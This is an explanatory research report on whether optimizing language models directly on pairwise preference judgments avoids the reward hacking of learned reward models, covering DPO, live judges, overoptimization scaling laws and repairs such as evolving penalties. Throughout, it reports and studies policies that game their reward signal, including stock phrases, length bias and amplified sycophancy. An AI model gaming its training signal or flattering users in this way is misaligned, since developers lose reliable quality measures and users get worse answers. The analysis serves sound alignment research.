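# Can optimizing directly on pairwise judgments avoid the reward hacking of learned reward models?

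## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce the kind of output people prefer. People, or AI models standing in for them, compare two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one. In the standard version, developers use those picks to train a second network, the reward model, to give any single output a numerical score. They then train the language model to maximize that score. With enough training, the language model tends to produce outputs that score well without being good. Researchers call this reward hacking, and one proposed solution is to drop the reward model and train the language model directly on the picks.

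Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, write that optimizing preferences directly has "the potential to avoid reward hacking". Experiments so far have had mixed results. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, trained image generators on the outcomes of pairwise contests instead of on scores and found that this substantially reduced reward hacking. But in a small preliminary test in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a judge model that picked the better of two solutions led to faster hacking than one that graded each solution separately.

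### One judgment, two routes

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people in 75 countries and 21 language models. One person asked whether the model knew who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and advised checking a current source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer.

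That verdict is a pairwise judgment. It ranks two outputs but includes no score or reason. The person may have liked the correct name, the caveat or the fuller sentence, so a reward model that has learned to favor long answers fits the verdict as well as one that has learned to favor the correct name.

The judge, called the comparison oracle in theoretical work, is whatever returns pairwise judgments on request. It can be a person, a language model with instructions, or, in a simulation, a program that has the ground truth. The policy is the model being trained, which assigns probabilities to outputs given a prompt.

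*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard way to train on pairwise judgments. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good demonstrations. They then sample pairs of answers from it, collect many thousands of judgments about which answer is better, and fit a reward model to those judgments. The reward model is typically a copy of the language model with an added layer that outputs one number. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model, now called the policy, to give answers that score higher. This approach is called two-stage RLHF after its last two steps, fitting the reward model and maximizing its score.

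The other route uses the verdict to update the policy, with no scorer in between. In the simplest case, the training step makes the Ramaphosa answer more probable and the Zuma answer less probable.

### From verdicts to scores

A reward model needs some rule that connects scores, which nobody observes, to verdicts, which people do give. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking items by paired comparison. It makes the probability that a judge prefers output $y_1$ to output $y_2$ depend only on the gap between their scores:

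$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $r$ is the score. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to every answer for a prompt changes none of these predictions, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores for the same prompt.

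Training fits the reward model by maximum likelihood. The penalty for each recorded judgment is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser. The penalty is 0.31 if the model scores the winning Ramaphosa answer one point above the Zuma answer, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the total penalty over all the recorded judgments.

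The logistic curve $\sigma$ is one choice of link function, which turns a difference in quality into a probability of preference. Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, explain how different link functions arise if each person's liking for an answer is a shared quality plus private noise. Gumbel noise gives the logistic curve, and normal noise gives the older probit model. Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, do not assume the link function is known. They require mainly that it rises smoothly with the quality gap, equals one half when the gap is zero and treats the two sides symmetrically.

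Even that weak assumption limits which preferences the model can represent. If a gap of 1 separates A from B and another gap of 1 separates B from C, then a gap of 2 separates A from C, and the Bradley–Terry model must predict 88% for A over C regardless of how judges compare them. It cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this as a decisive disadvantage of link functions, because human feedback need not be transitive. Munos and colleagues add that a population can have cyclic preferences on average even when every person in it is consistent. A reward model can therefore go wrong because it estimates the scores badly or because no scores fit the preferences.

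### What the policy maximizes

With the reward model $\hat r$ fixed, the second stage looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's outputs. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model before preference training. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average of $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over the policy's outputs. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the policy concentrates on outputs that the reference policy rarely produces. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

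A toy case shows the trade-off between score and divergence. Suppose only the two South African answers exist, the reference policy gives each half the time, and the reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer one point higher. Raising that answer's probability from 50% to 73% adds 0.23 to the average score and produces a divergence of 0.11. Raising it to 90% adds 0.40 and produces a divergence of 0.37. At $\beta = 1$ the best probability is 73%, the same figure that the Bradley–Terry model gives for a one-point lead. Direct preference optimization uses this correspondence. At $\beta = 0.1$ the best policy gives the Zuma answer only about once in 22,000 replies.

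Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It preserves variety in the outputs, and it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. The second reason matters more here. But the penalty for a given divergence is the same whether the policy is moving toward better answers or toward answers that the reward model overrates.

Liu and colleagues formalize the danger, writing $u$ for the true usefulness of an output and $\hat r$ for the fitted score. The reward model can be accurate on average over the recorded comparisons and still badly overrate some outputs, and maximizing $\hat r$ steers the policy toward those outputs. Training also changes which outputs get scored, because the policy comes to write things that were rare or absent when people gave their judgments. The typical symptoms are repetitive, wordy or stylistically exaggerated answers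 that people dislike. Controlled experiments have measured this pattern, called overoptimization, in which true quality rises, peaks and falls while the score keeps climbing.

Reward hacking is harder to define precisely than the examples suggest. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) calls a proxy reward "unhackable" if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward, and shows that almost no proxy meets this condition over all possible randomized policies. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the condition too restrictive, since only the true reward itself, up to scaling, would satisfy it. It argues that a definition should also exclude signals that were never decent proxies and specify how low the true reward must fall to count as hacking. A looser definition is enough for this report, in which reward hacking means scoring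 well on the training signal in ways that do not serve the goal the signal stands for. This definition does not require a reward model, because a policy could in principle hack a judge too, and excluding that case would assume an answer to the report's question.

The problem affects some kinds of training more than others. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists three current sources of reward: a program that verifies the answer, a language model that grades against a rubric, and a reward model fitted to preferences. Programs can verify much of mathematics and coding. They cannot verify answers to open-ended requests, so the preference reward model remains attractive there, and dropping it would matter most for those requests.

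### Three things called "direct"

Researchers use "direct" for at least three procedures, and evidence about one often says little about the others.

(a) One approach is to fit the policy to a fixed set of comparisons. The best-known example is direct preference optimization, which replaces both stages of the standard pipeline with a single classification problem. The policy need not generate any text during training. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced the method, say that it works "without explicit reward modeling". They specify "explicit" because the policy's probabilities, relative to those of the reference policy, still encode an implicit reward.

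(b) The second is to query a judge live, on outputs that the policy has just produced. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) illustrate one step in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. Given a request for places to visit in Paris, the current policy writes two answers, one recommending Notre-Dame and the other a trip to the countryside instead. A language model acting as judge picks one, the policy updates at once, and the cycle repeats with a new prompt. In their experiments the judge was a much larger model than the policy, because asking people at every step would cost too much. Zhang and Ying also query a judge live, but they compare outputs of the current policy with those of a slightly altered copy and move toward whichever wins.

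(c) The third keeps a learned model but changes what it predicts. A pairwise preference model reads two outputs and estimates which one people would prefer. The policy then trains on its win rate, the share of these comparisons it wins. In Wang and colleagues' method, the policy generates a group of images for one prompt, the preference model compares every pair, and an image that beats three of the other four earns a reward of 0.75. Munos and colleagues seek a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, which turns training into a game.

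| Procedure | What developers fit to judgments | What stays frozen while the policy trains | Whose outputs the judgments cover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard pipeline | Reward model | Reward model, reference policy | Usually an earlier model's |
| (a) Recorded comparisons | Policy, with its implicit reward | File of judgments, reference policy | An earlier or different model's |
| (b) Live judge | Policy | Judge and its instructions; usually a reference policy | The current policy's |
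| (c) Learned win rates | Pairwise preference model | Preference model; usually a reference policy | Usually an earlier model's |

Guo and colleagues point out that the methods being compared can differ in several separate ways: whether they use a reward model, whether they train on-policy (on outputs of the current policy), and whether they get feedback during training. Standard RLHF trains on-policy with feedback at every step, but the feedback comes from a reward model fitted to older outputs. Replacing RLHF with direct preference optimization removes both the separate reward model and the fresh outputs. If the result gets better or worse, the experiment alone doesn't show which change was responsible.

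Current practice also mixes the categories. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a large open-weight model with what the company calls a generative reward model, a language model that compares the policy's answer with a fixed "anchor" answer and returns one of five verdicts, from strongly disfavored to strongly favored. Each verdict is converted to a number between 0 and 1, which reinforcement learning maximizes. The signal is pairwise, as in (c), but it comes from a judge reading new outputs, as in (b), and the policy can learn to exploit it. The team preferred pairwise verdicts to single scores partly because the scores within each group of answers covered only about a quarter of the available range. It still had to add two graders to penalize common ways of gaming the pairwise reward, such as asking needless follow-up questions.

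### The argument for "yes"

The case that direct optimization avoids the reward hacking of learned reward models rarely appears in full. Spelled out, it needs five premises.

1. The harm comes from errors in the fitted reward model. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, trace standard RLHF to two approximations: that scores can stand in for pairwise preferences, and that a reward model fitted to collected data will generalize to the new outputs of the policy. Zhang and Ying add overfitting and the lack of any ground truth against which to check a reward model. If these are the source of the trouble, the judgments themselves are innocent.

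2. A direct method contains no such model. With no fitted scorer, there are no scorer's errors to find. How much this premise covers depends on what counts as a model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues credit direct preference optimization with escaping the second approximation, generalization by a separate reward model, but say that it still leans heavily on the first.

3. The judgments stay correct on the outputs that the policy comes to produce. Training moves the policy into new territory, and the signal has to remain good there. Even human standards shift along the way. Reflection AI collected fresh human labels every two weeks and found that raters comparing early checkpoints gave most weight to coverage, while for later, stronger checkpoints focus mattered more.

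4. Comparisons alone suffice to reach the optimum, at an affordable number of queries. A verdict carries at most one bit, and says nothing about how much better the winner is. Zhang and Ying prove that a policy can improve on such bits without a reward model or a known link function, though their guarantee is for reaching a point where no small change helps noticeably, which need not be the best policy. The price in queries is a separate matter, and for a network with billions of parameters it could decide the issue.

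5. What the judge prefers is what is wanted. Liu and colleagues note that training on AI feedback substitutes the judge model's probability of preferring an answer for the human one, so any bias in the judge becomes part of the target. People have biases of their own. A person who likes confident answers will pass that taste on with or without a reward model in the middle.

Under premises 1 and 2, a direct method removes the known cause of the harm. The other three premises rule out new causes that could replace it. Premises 3 and 5 can fail separately, though they are easy to confuse. A judge may share the developers' goals on ordinary answers but become unreliable on the strange ones that a heavily trained policy produces. Or it may consistently prefer flattery from the start, so that its judgments are stable but wrong.

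The three procedures also rely on different premises. A fixed file contains no verdicts on the policy's new outputs, so the method must extrapolate from old ones and relies mostly on premise 3. A live judge supplies those verdicts, but developers must pay for each query and trust each answer, so this method relies mostly on premises 4 and 5. Using learned win rates seems weakest on premise 2, since a pairwise preference model is itself a network fitted to judgments. Munos and colleagues reply that a single-output score is implicitly a comparison with whatever outputs were in the training data, whereas a model that sees both outputs doesn't need that hidden baseline and should depend much less on where the data came from. However, their argument assumes unlimited data, and a preference model fitted to a finite file must still extrapolate to pairs unlike any it was trained on.

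## How optimization exploits a learned reward model

According to Premise 1, errors in the fitted reward model cause reward hacking. Simulations partly support this premise. In them, a policy can lose true quality by exploiting such errors even when every label used to train the reward model is correct. But researchers define the labels as correct in these simulations, so the results don't show how much harm wrong labels cause.

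### When a proxy and the truth disagree

Skalse and colleagues define the problem for a pair of reward functions. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the average reward that a policy $\pi$ earns under each. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

If $J_1$ is the proxy and $J_2$ the truth, a move from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ looks like progress and is a loss.

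In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would prefer the latter. This pair of proxy and true reward is therefore hackable. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom equally, no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner.

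The proxy that leaves out only the kitchen can be hacked once the robot can act at random. Always cleaning just the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. Cleaning only the attic, 60% of the time, earns 0.6 under both, so switching to it raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. Language models choose their outputs at random, so Skalse and colleagues' result that almost no proxy is unhackable over all randomized policies applies to them. The result also covers a win rate against a fixed rival, because that too is an average of one number per output.

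Skalse and colleagues stress, though, that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Their definition does not specify how much optimization it takes before quality falls, so that has to be measured.

### The founding measurement

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having human raters measure true quality at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and defined true quality as its score. They generated 100,000 comparisons, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as the winner, and held back a tenth for validation. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest.

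They then optimized against each proxy in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ answers from the unchanged initial policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights to raise the proxy score. In both cases they tracked the gold score of the resulting answers as the KL divergence from the initial policy grew. For best-of-$n$, the divergence has an exact formula, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives about 6 for a thousand samples.

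The gold score rose, peaked and fell. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and the initial policy's gold score set to zero, two simple curves fit the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

Here $a$ governs the early gains and $b$ the losses that build up later. Each method and each proxy has its own values.

The gold score peaks where its derivative is zero. For best-of-$n$, $a - 2bd = 0$, so the peak is at $d = a/2b$. For reinforcement learning, $a - b\log d - b = 0$, so the peak is at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, where the gold score is $b \cdot d$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$, a KL divergence of about 20, with a gain of 1.8. If training continues to $d = e^{2.5} \approx 12.2$, a divergence of about 148, the gain falls to zero. The proxy score rises throughout, so a developer who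 watches only the proxy would miss the decline.

For best-of-$n$, if $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the peak would be at a divergence of 6.25, or roughly 1,400 samples per prompt.

Gao and colleagues chose the two formulas because they fit the data, and had no theory that predicts them. They settled on the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, before running the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$, where the prediction held. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it probably fails for very small amounts of training.

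Reinforcement learning also needs a far larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to reach the same proxy score, so a KL of 20 doesn't represent the same amount of optimization for both methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies did better. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could keep $a$ the same for all proxy sizes, with only $b$ falling as the proxy grew. Small changes in $b$ have a large effect on the peak because $b$ appears in an exponent. In the example above, lowering $b$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a divergence of 20 to 106 and raises the gain there from 1.8 to 3.1.

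More comparisons also improved proxies of every size, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, they all did little better than chance. Using four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, whereas repeating the same data four times had no effect on it.

A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both.

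The least encouraging result for standard practice is that, at a given divergence, the KL penalty raised the proxy score without measurably improving the gold score. In effect, it stopped training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their hyperparameters, but evidence from other setups is also unfavorable to strong penalties. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained story-writing policies on a live judge's verdicts and got the highest gold ratings with the weakest penalty it tried.

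Gao and colleagues did not find a clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one, and it bears directly on whether dropping the reward model helps. Suppose the true quality of each possible output is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A developer has $M$ recorded comparisons and a divergence budget $K$, and a share $p$ of all outputs is relevant to any given prompt. Then the average gain in true quality is at most

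$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The data part of the bound depends on how many outputs were compared. $M$ comparisons include at most $2M$ outputs, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other output, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of those $2pM$. The best of $N$ normal draws exceeds the average by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$. With $\sigma = p = 1$, the ceiling is 3.8 for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, a 37% increase from 500 times as much data. The budget $K$, which limits how far the policy can move, should therefore grow with the logarithm of $M$, because any divergence beyond that adds no true quality and risks overoptimization.

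The proof lets the policy use the comparisons in any way, with or without a reward model. So for a fixed set of comparisons, a direct method faces the same ceiling as a reward model. The proof assumes that someone chose the pairs in advance without knowing which outputs were good, so it doesn't cover a live judge that compares the policy's latest outputs. It also doesn't account for similarity between outputs, because it assumes independent draws, which rule out learning about one answer from another. Real reward models depend on that kind of learning.

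The experiments fit the theory better than these assumptions would suggest. Aouad and colleagues repeated the 2022 design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. With error-free labels, a linear fit in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold score. The trend held when noise flipped a third of the labels. They selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already produced and did not train a policy, so this updates only the best-of-$n$ half of the 2022 work.

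*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) finds the same pattern on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, where accuracy under ordinary best-of-$n$ rises and then falls as $n$ grows. But the pattern isn't universal. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies four possible courses for true reward as optimization gets stronger: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and decline from the start. Which one occurs depends on the kind of error in the proxy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest harmless case, a proxy that overstates every output's reward by the same amount. Optimization does no damage in this case because the outputs are still ranked correctly.

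### Noise, unfamiliar outputs and biased labels

Harmful errors come from at least three sources, and removing the reward model affects each of them differently.

**Selection on noise.** Suppose the proxy score is the true score $X$ plus independent random error $Z$. Whatever has the highest proxy score probably owes some of that to luck. If both parts follow normal distributions, each extra point of proxy score brings on average

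$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

points of true score. With equal variances, half of every apparent gain is real. Noise of this kind makes results disappointing, but it can't make them fall, since the fraction is always positive. Gao and colleagues conclude that the decline they measured must come from noise with a less convenient distribution or from something else.

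**Wrong scores on unfamiliar outputs.** Gao and colleagues attribute most of the $b$ term, and therefore most of the decline, to errors the reward model makes as the policy's outputs move away from the training data. Suppose longer answers are always better in the comparisons because none of them is very long. The reward model learns that length is good, and the policy then produces answers far longer than any in the data, for which the rule no longer holds. This attribution is their interpretation of the curves; they did not isolate the cause in a separate experiment. It fits their finding that $b$ shrinks as proxies get larger and presumably generalize better.

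The labels themselves can be biased, because people may prefer the wrong answer. The 2022 design excludes such biases by construction, which Gao and colleagues name as their main limitation, but human data contain them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that a simple preference for length matches 57.1% of human verdicts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, and 57.7% of those in PRISM. Some of that preference is legitimate, since a longer answer is sometimes better. The paper also cites evidence that agreement with the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of which answer people prefer.

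A slight bias in people's judgments can dominate a trained policy. If a reference policy gives two equally good answers equally often, and people pick the longer one 57% of the time, a reward model that fits these choices perfectly scores the longer answer 0.28 points higher. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1, the policy that maximizes score minus penalty then gives the longer answer 94% of the time, even though the reward model has no fitting error.

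*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes the same mechanism for flattery. According to the summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), optimization increases endorsement of the user's view if answers that endorse it tend to score higher among the starting policy's outputs (a positive covariance between endorsement and score).

A live judge could plausibly solve the problem of noise. A reward model's errors are fixed, so an answer it overrates by chance gets the same inflated score every time, and the policy can settle on that answer. If a live judge errs at random, its verdict on the same pair may change the next time, so its errors slow learning but don't give the policy a fixed target. A live judge can also evaluate the policy's unfamiliar outputs, though its verdicts have to be correct. A dataset of recorded judgments doesn't provide verdicts on those outputs,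 and its noise is as fixed as a reward model's. Researchers have since fitted the same rise-and-fall curves to methods that train on such datasets.

Biased labels would cause the same problem without a learned reward model. The 94% in the example depends only on the preferences and the penalty. Direct preference optimization aims at the same optimum, so it would amplify the preference for length by the same amount. Premise 1 therefore holds in the simulations, where the labels cannot be wrong, but only partly for human judgments.

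### What repairs achieve

Developers can try to repair a bad reward model instead of dropping it. A fair test of a direct method therefore compares it with a reward model that someone has tried to repair.

The earliest popular fix was to train an ensemble of reward models and use their average or lowest score, so that the policy would have to exploit errors in all of them. According to *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026), ensembles reduce hacking but don't eliminate it, because models trained in similar ways make the same systematic errors.

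Other fixes address the reward model's uncertainty. *From Curiosity to Caution* uses pessimism, which means lowering the scores of answers the reward model has little basis to judge, and accuracy on GSM8K then keeps improving as $n$ grows. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) points to a flaw in group relative policy optimization, a now common training algorithm. The algorithm rescales the scores within each group of answers without accounting for how uncertain the reward model is about each one, so the policy may learn most from the answers whose scores are least reliable.

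A more direct remedy for unfamiliar outputs is to collect judgments on them and refit the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this in simulation in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each of four rounds, they sampled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, labeled the pairs with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, fitted a new proxy reward model of 70 or 160 million parameters, and trained a 410-million-parameter policy against it. They ran nearly every variant with eight random seeds.

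After a single round, the gold score collapsed at high divergence, dropping below zero past a KL of about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive at high divergence for every tested way of combining the data. The best method was to fit each new reward model to all the comparisons collected so far and restart the policy from the reference policy each round. Averaging the reward models from successive rounds did no better than using the latest one, at least at the smaller size. Most variants stopped improving much after three rounds, and every design still showed some overoptimization after four.

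Gao and colleagues predicted diminishing returns of this kind. If $k$ rounds of fresh data each cover an equal part of the distance $d$, the reward on their reinforcement learning curve rises by $b\,d\log k$. Going from one round to two adds $0.69\,bd$, while going from three to four adds $0.29\,bd$. The prediction assumes that each round continues from the previous round's policy, but this approach worked worst in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. Policies that overoptimized early rarely recovered, even with a better reward model.

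Iterated RLHF collects new judgments on the current policy's outputs but still uses a learned reward model. Comparing it with a live judge is therefore fairer than comparing RLHF that uses a single round of data.

The models in that study were tiny by current standards. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (October 2026) shows both the problem and a repair at a more realistic scale, using an already post-trained model with 35 billion parameters. The team trained it for 200 steps on clinical counseling and story writing, two tasks that no program can verify. When the reward model was the only training signal, the reward score rose steadily, while results on separate benchmarks improved and then declined. By the end, about 60% of counseling replies opened with "Okay", up from almost none, and nearly every story contained the word "galactic", regardless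 of the prompt.

The repair, called Dynalize, leaves the reward model as it is and adds penalties during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent outputs with their scores, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to reward, and writes at most one new penalty. A smaller model checks every output against the current list, and each match lowers the score by half a point. Penalties drop off the list when the policy stops triggering them. The counseling run produced 20 penalties in total, for habits such as asking several questions in one reply.

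| Task and benchmark scale | Training signal | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counseling (1–6) | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counseling (1–6) | With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories (0–100) | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories (0–100) | With evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties raised peak quality and slowed the decline that followed, so the gain is more than early stopping could deliver. Quality still fell slightly after the peak on both tasks. Language models assigned all of these scores. For the counseling task, two more graders rescored the same conversations, and all three graders rated the penalized policy higher.

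The same team also tried to fix the reward model itself. They built about 15,000 new pairs, each comparing a clean answer with one that showed the discovered habits, added them to the original 30,000 or so, and retrained. The policy hacked the new reward model too, mostly through different habits. The standard test, accuracy in predicting held-out human preferences, did not reveal this weakness. The old model scored 78.48% and the new one 78.61%. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes the same pattern in general terms, in which correcting one bias redirects optimization toward others.

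This result looks worse for refitting than Wolf and colleagues' does, but they collected new verdicts from the gold model in every round. Dynalize refitted only once and chose the winners in the new pairs using its own penalties and the old reward model's scores, without new human judgments. Refitting on true labels over several rounds might have done better, but it would have required collecting those labels. Dynalize avoids this by having a language model check every training output, which gives the policy a second grader to exploit.

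## Training a policy on recorded comparisons

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the most widely used direct method, uses the reward model's loss with the score rewritten in terms of the policy's own probabilities. DPO therefore still fits a scorer, so it doesn't satisfy premise 2, that direct methods have no fitted scorer whose errors the policy can exploit. In experiments, DPO policies overoptimize in much the same way as policies trained against a separate reward model.

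### How the reward model moves into the policy

The derivation starts from the objective of standard RLHF, the average score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. For any score $r$, define the policy

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This policy multiplies each of the reference policy's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. Dividing by the normalizer $Z(x)$ makes the results add up to one. With this definition, the objective for a single prompt becomes

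$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r).$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies match, so $\pi_r$ is the optimum.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues get around this by solving for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

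$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two scores, so the term $\beta\log Z(x)$, which is the same for both answers, cancels. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss for a recorded judgment with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

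Every quantity in it is a probability that a language model can compute for a given text.

The implicit reward is $\hat r(x,y) = \beta\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$. In the South African example, with $\beta = 1$, the best policy raises the probability of the Ramaphosa answer from 50% to 73%, which gives implicit rewards of 0.38 for that answer and −0.62 for the Zuma answer. If the original scores were 1 and 0, each implicit reward is lower than the original score by 0.62, which is $\log Z$, and the gap between the two answers is still one point.

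In their paper, subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function has an equivalent of this form. The two differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, which changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. DPO can therefore represent any preferences that a Bradley–Terry reward model can, including mistaken ones.

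Each training step raises the log probability of the winner $y_w$ and lowers that of the loser $y_l$, with a weight of $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w))$, where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. The weight is 0.5 at the start, 0.27 once the winner's reward is one point higher than the loser's, and 0.05 once it is three points higher, so pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly get the most weight. In the experiments in "Direct Preference Optimization", the model could degenerate without this weight.

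In two-stage RLHF, reinforcement learning moves the policy gradually toward the optimum for a separate reward model, and developers can stop it early. A DPO policy, by contrast, is always the exact optimum for its own implicit reward. If training inflates the implicit reward of an answer that nobody judged, the policy already gives that answer more often.

### The same hump

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether this matters in practice. They compared three methods that differ only in how the loss depends on the gap $u$ between the winner's and the loser's implicit rewards:

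$$\text{DPO: } -\log\sigma(u), \qquad \text{IPO: } (u-1)^2, \qquad \text{SLiC: } \max(0,\,1-u).$$

The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap $u$ widens, from 0.31 at $u=1$ to 0.05 at $u=3$, and never reaches zero. Most recorded pairs have only one judgment, so DPO can keep widening the gap even where people would split 60 to 40. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argued that DPO's ever-falling loss leaves the KL constraint with little effect. They proposed identity preference optimization (IPO), which has a target gap of 1 and penalizes overshooting it. Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) stops widening the gap once it reaches 1.

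The team trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used seven values of $\beta$ for each method and size. GPT-4 compared each policy's summaries with those in the dataset, and the team used the share of comparisons the policy won as the measure of true quality.

For all three methods, win rates rose with KL divergence up to a point and then fell. With loose KL control, the best checkpoint came after about 25% of one pass through the data, and further training lowered the win rate while the divergence kept growing. So the decline doesn't require many passes over the same comparisons.

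The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest and started to overoptimize almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimized less. IPO at 6.9 billion parameters did best, with little or no overoptimization. This is some evidence that a loss with a fixed target helps, at least when the model is large enough.

The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning against a reward model also fits these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. However, a quadratic in the square root of the divergence fits about equally well, so the data are stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than that they follow that particular formula.

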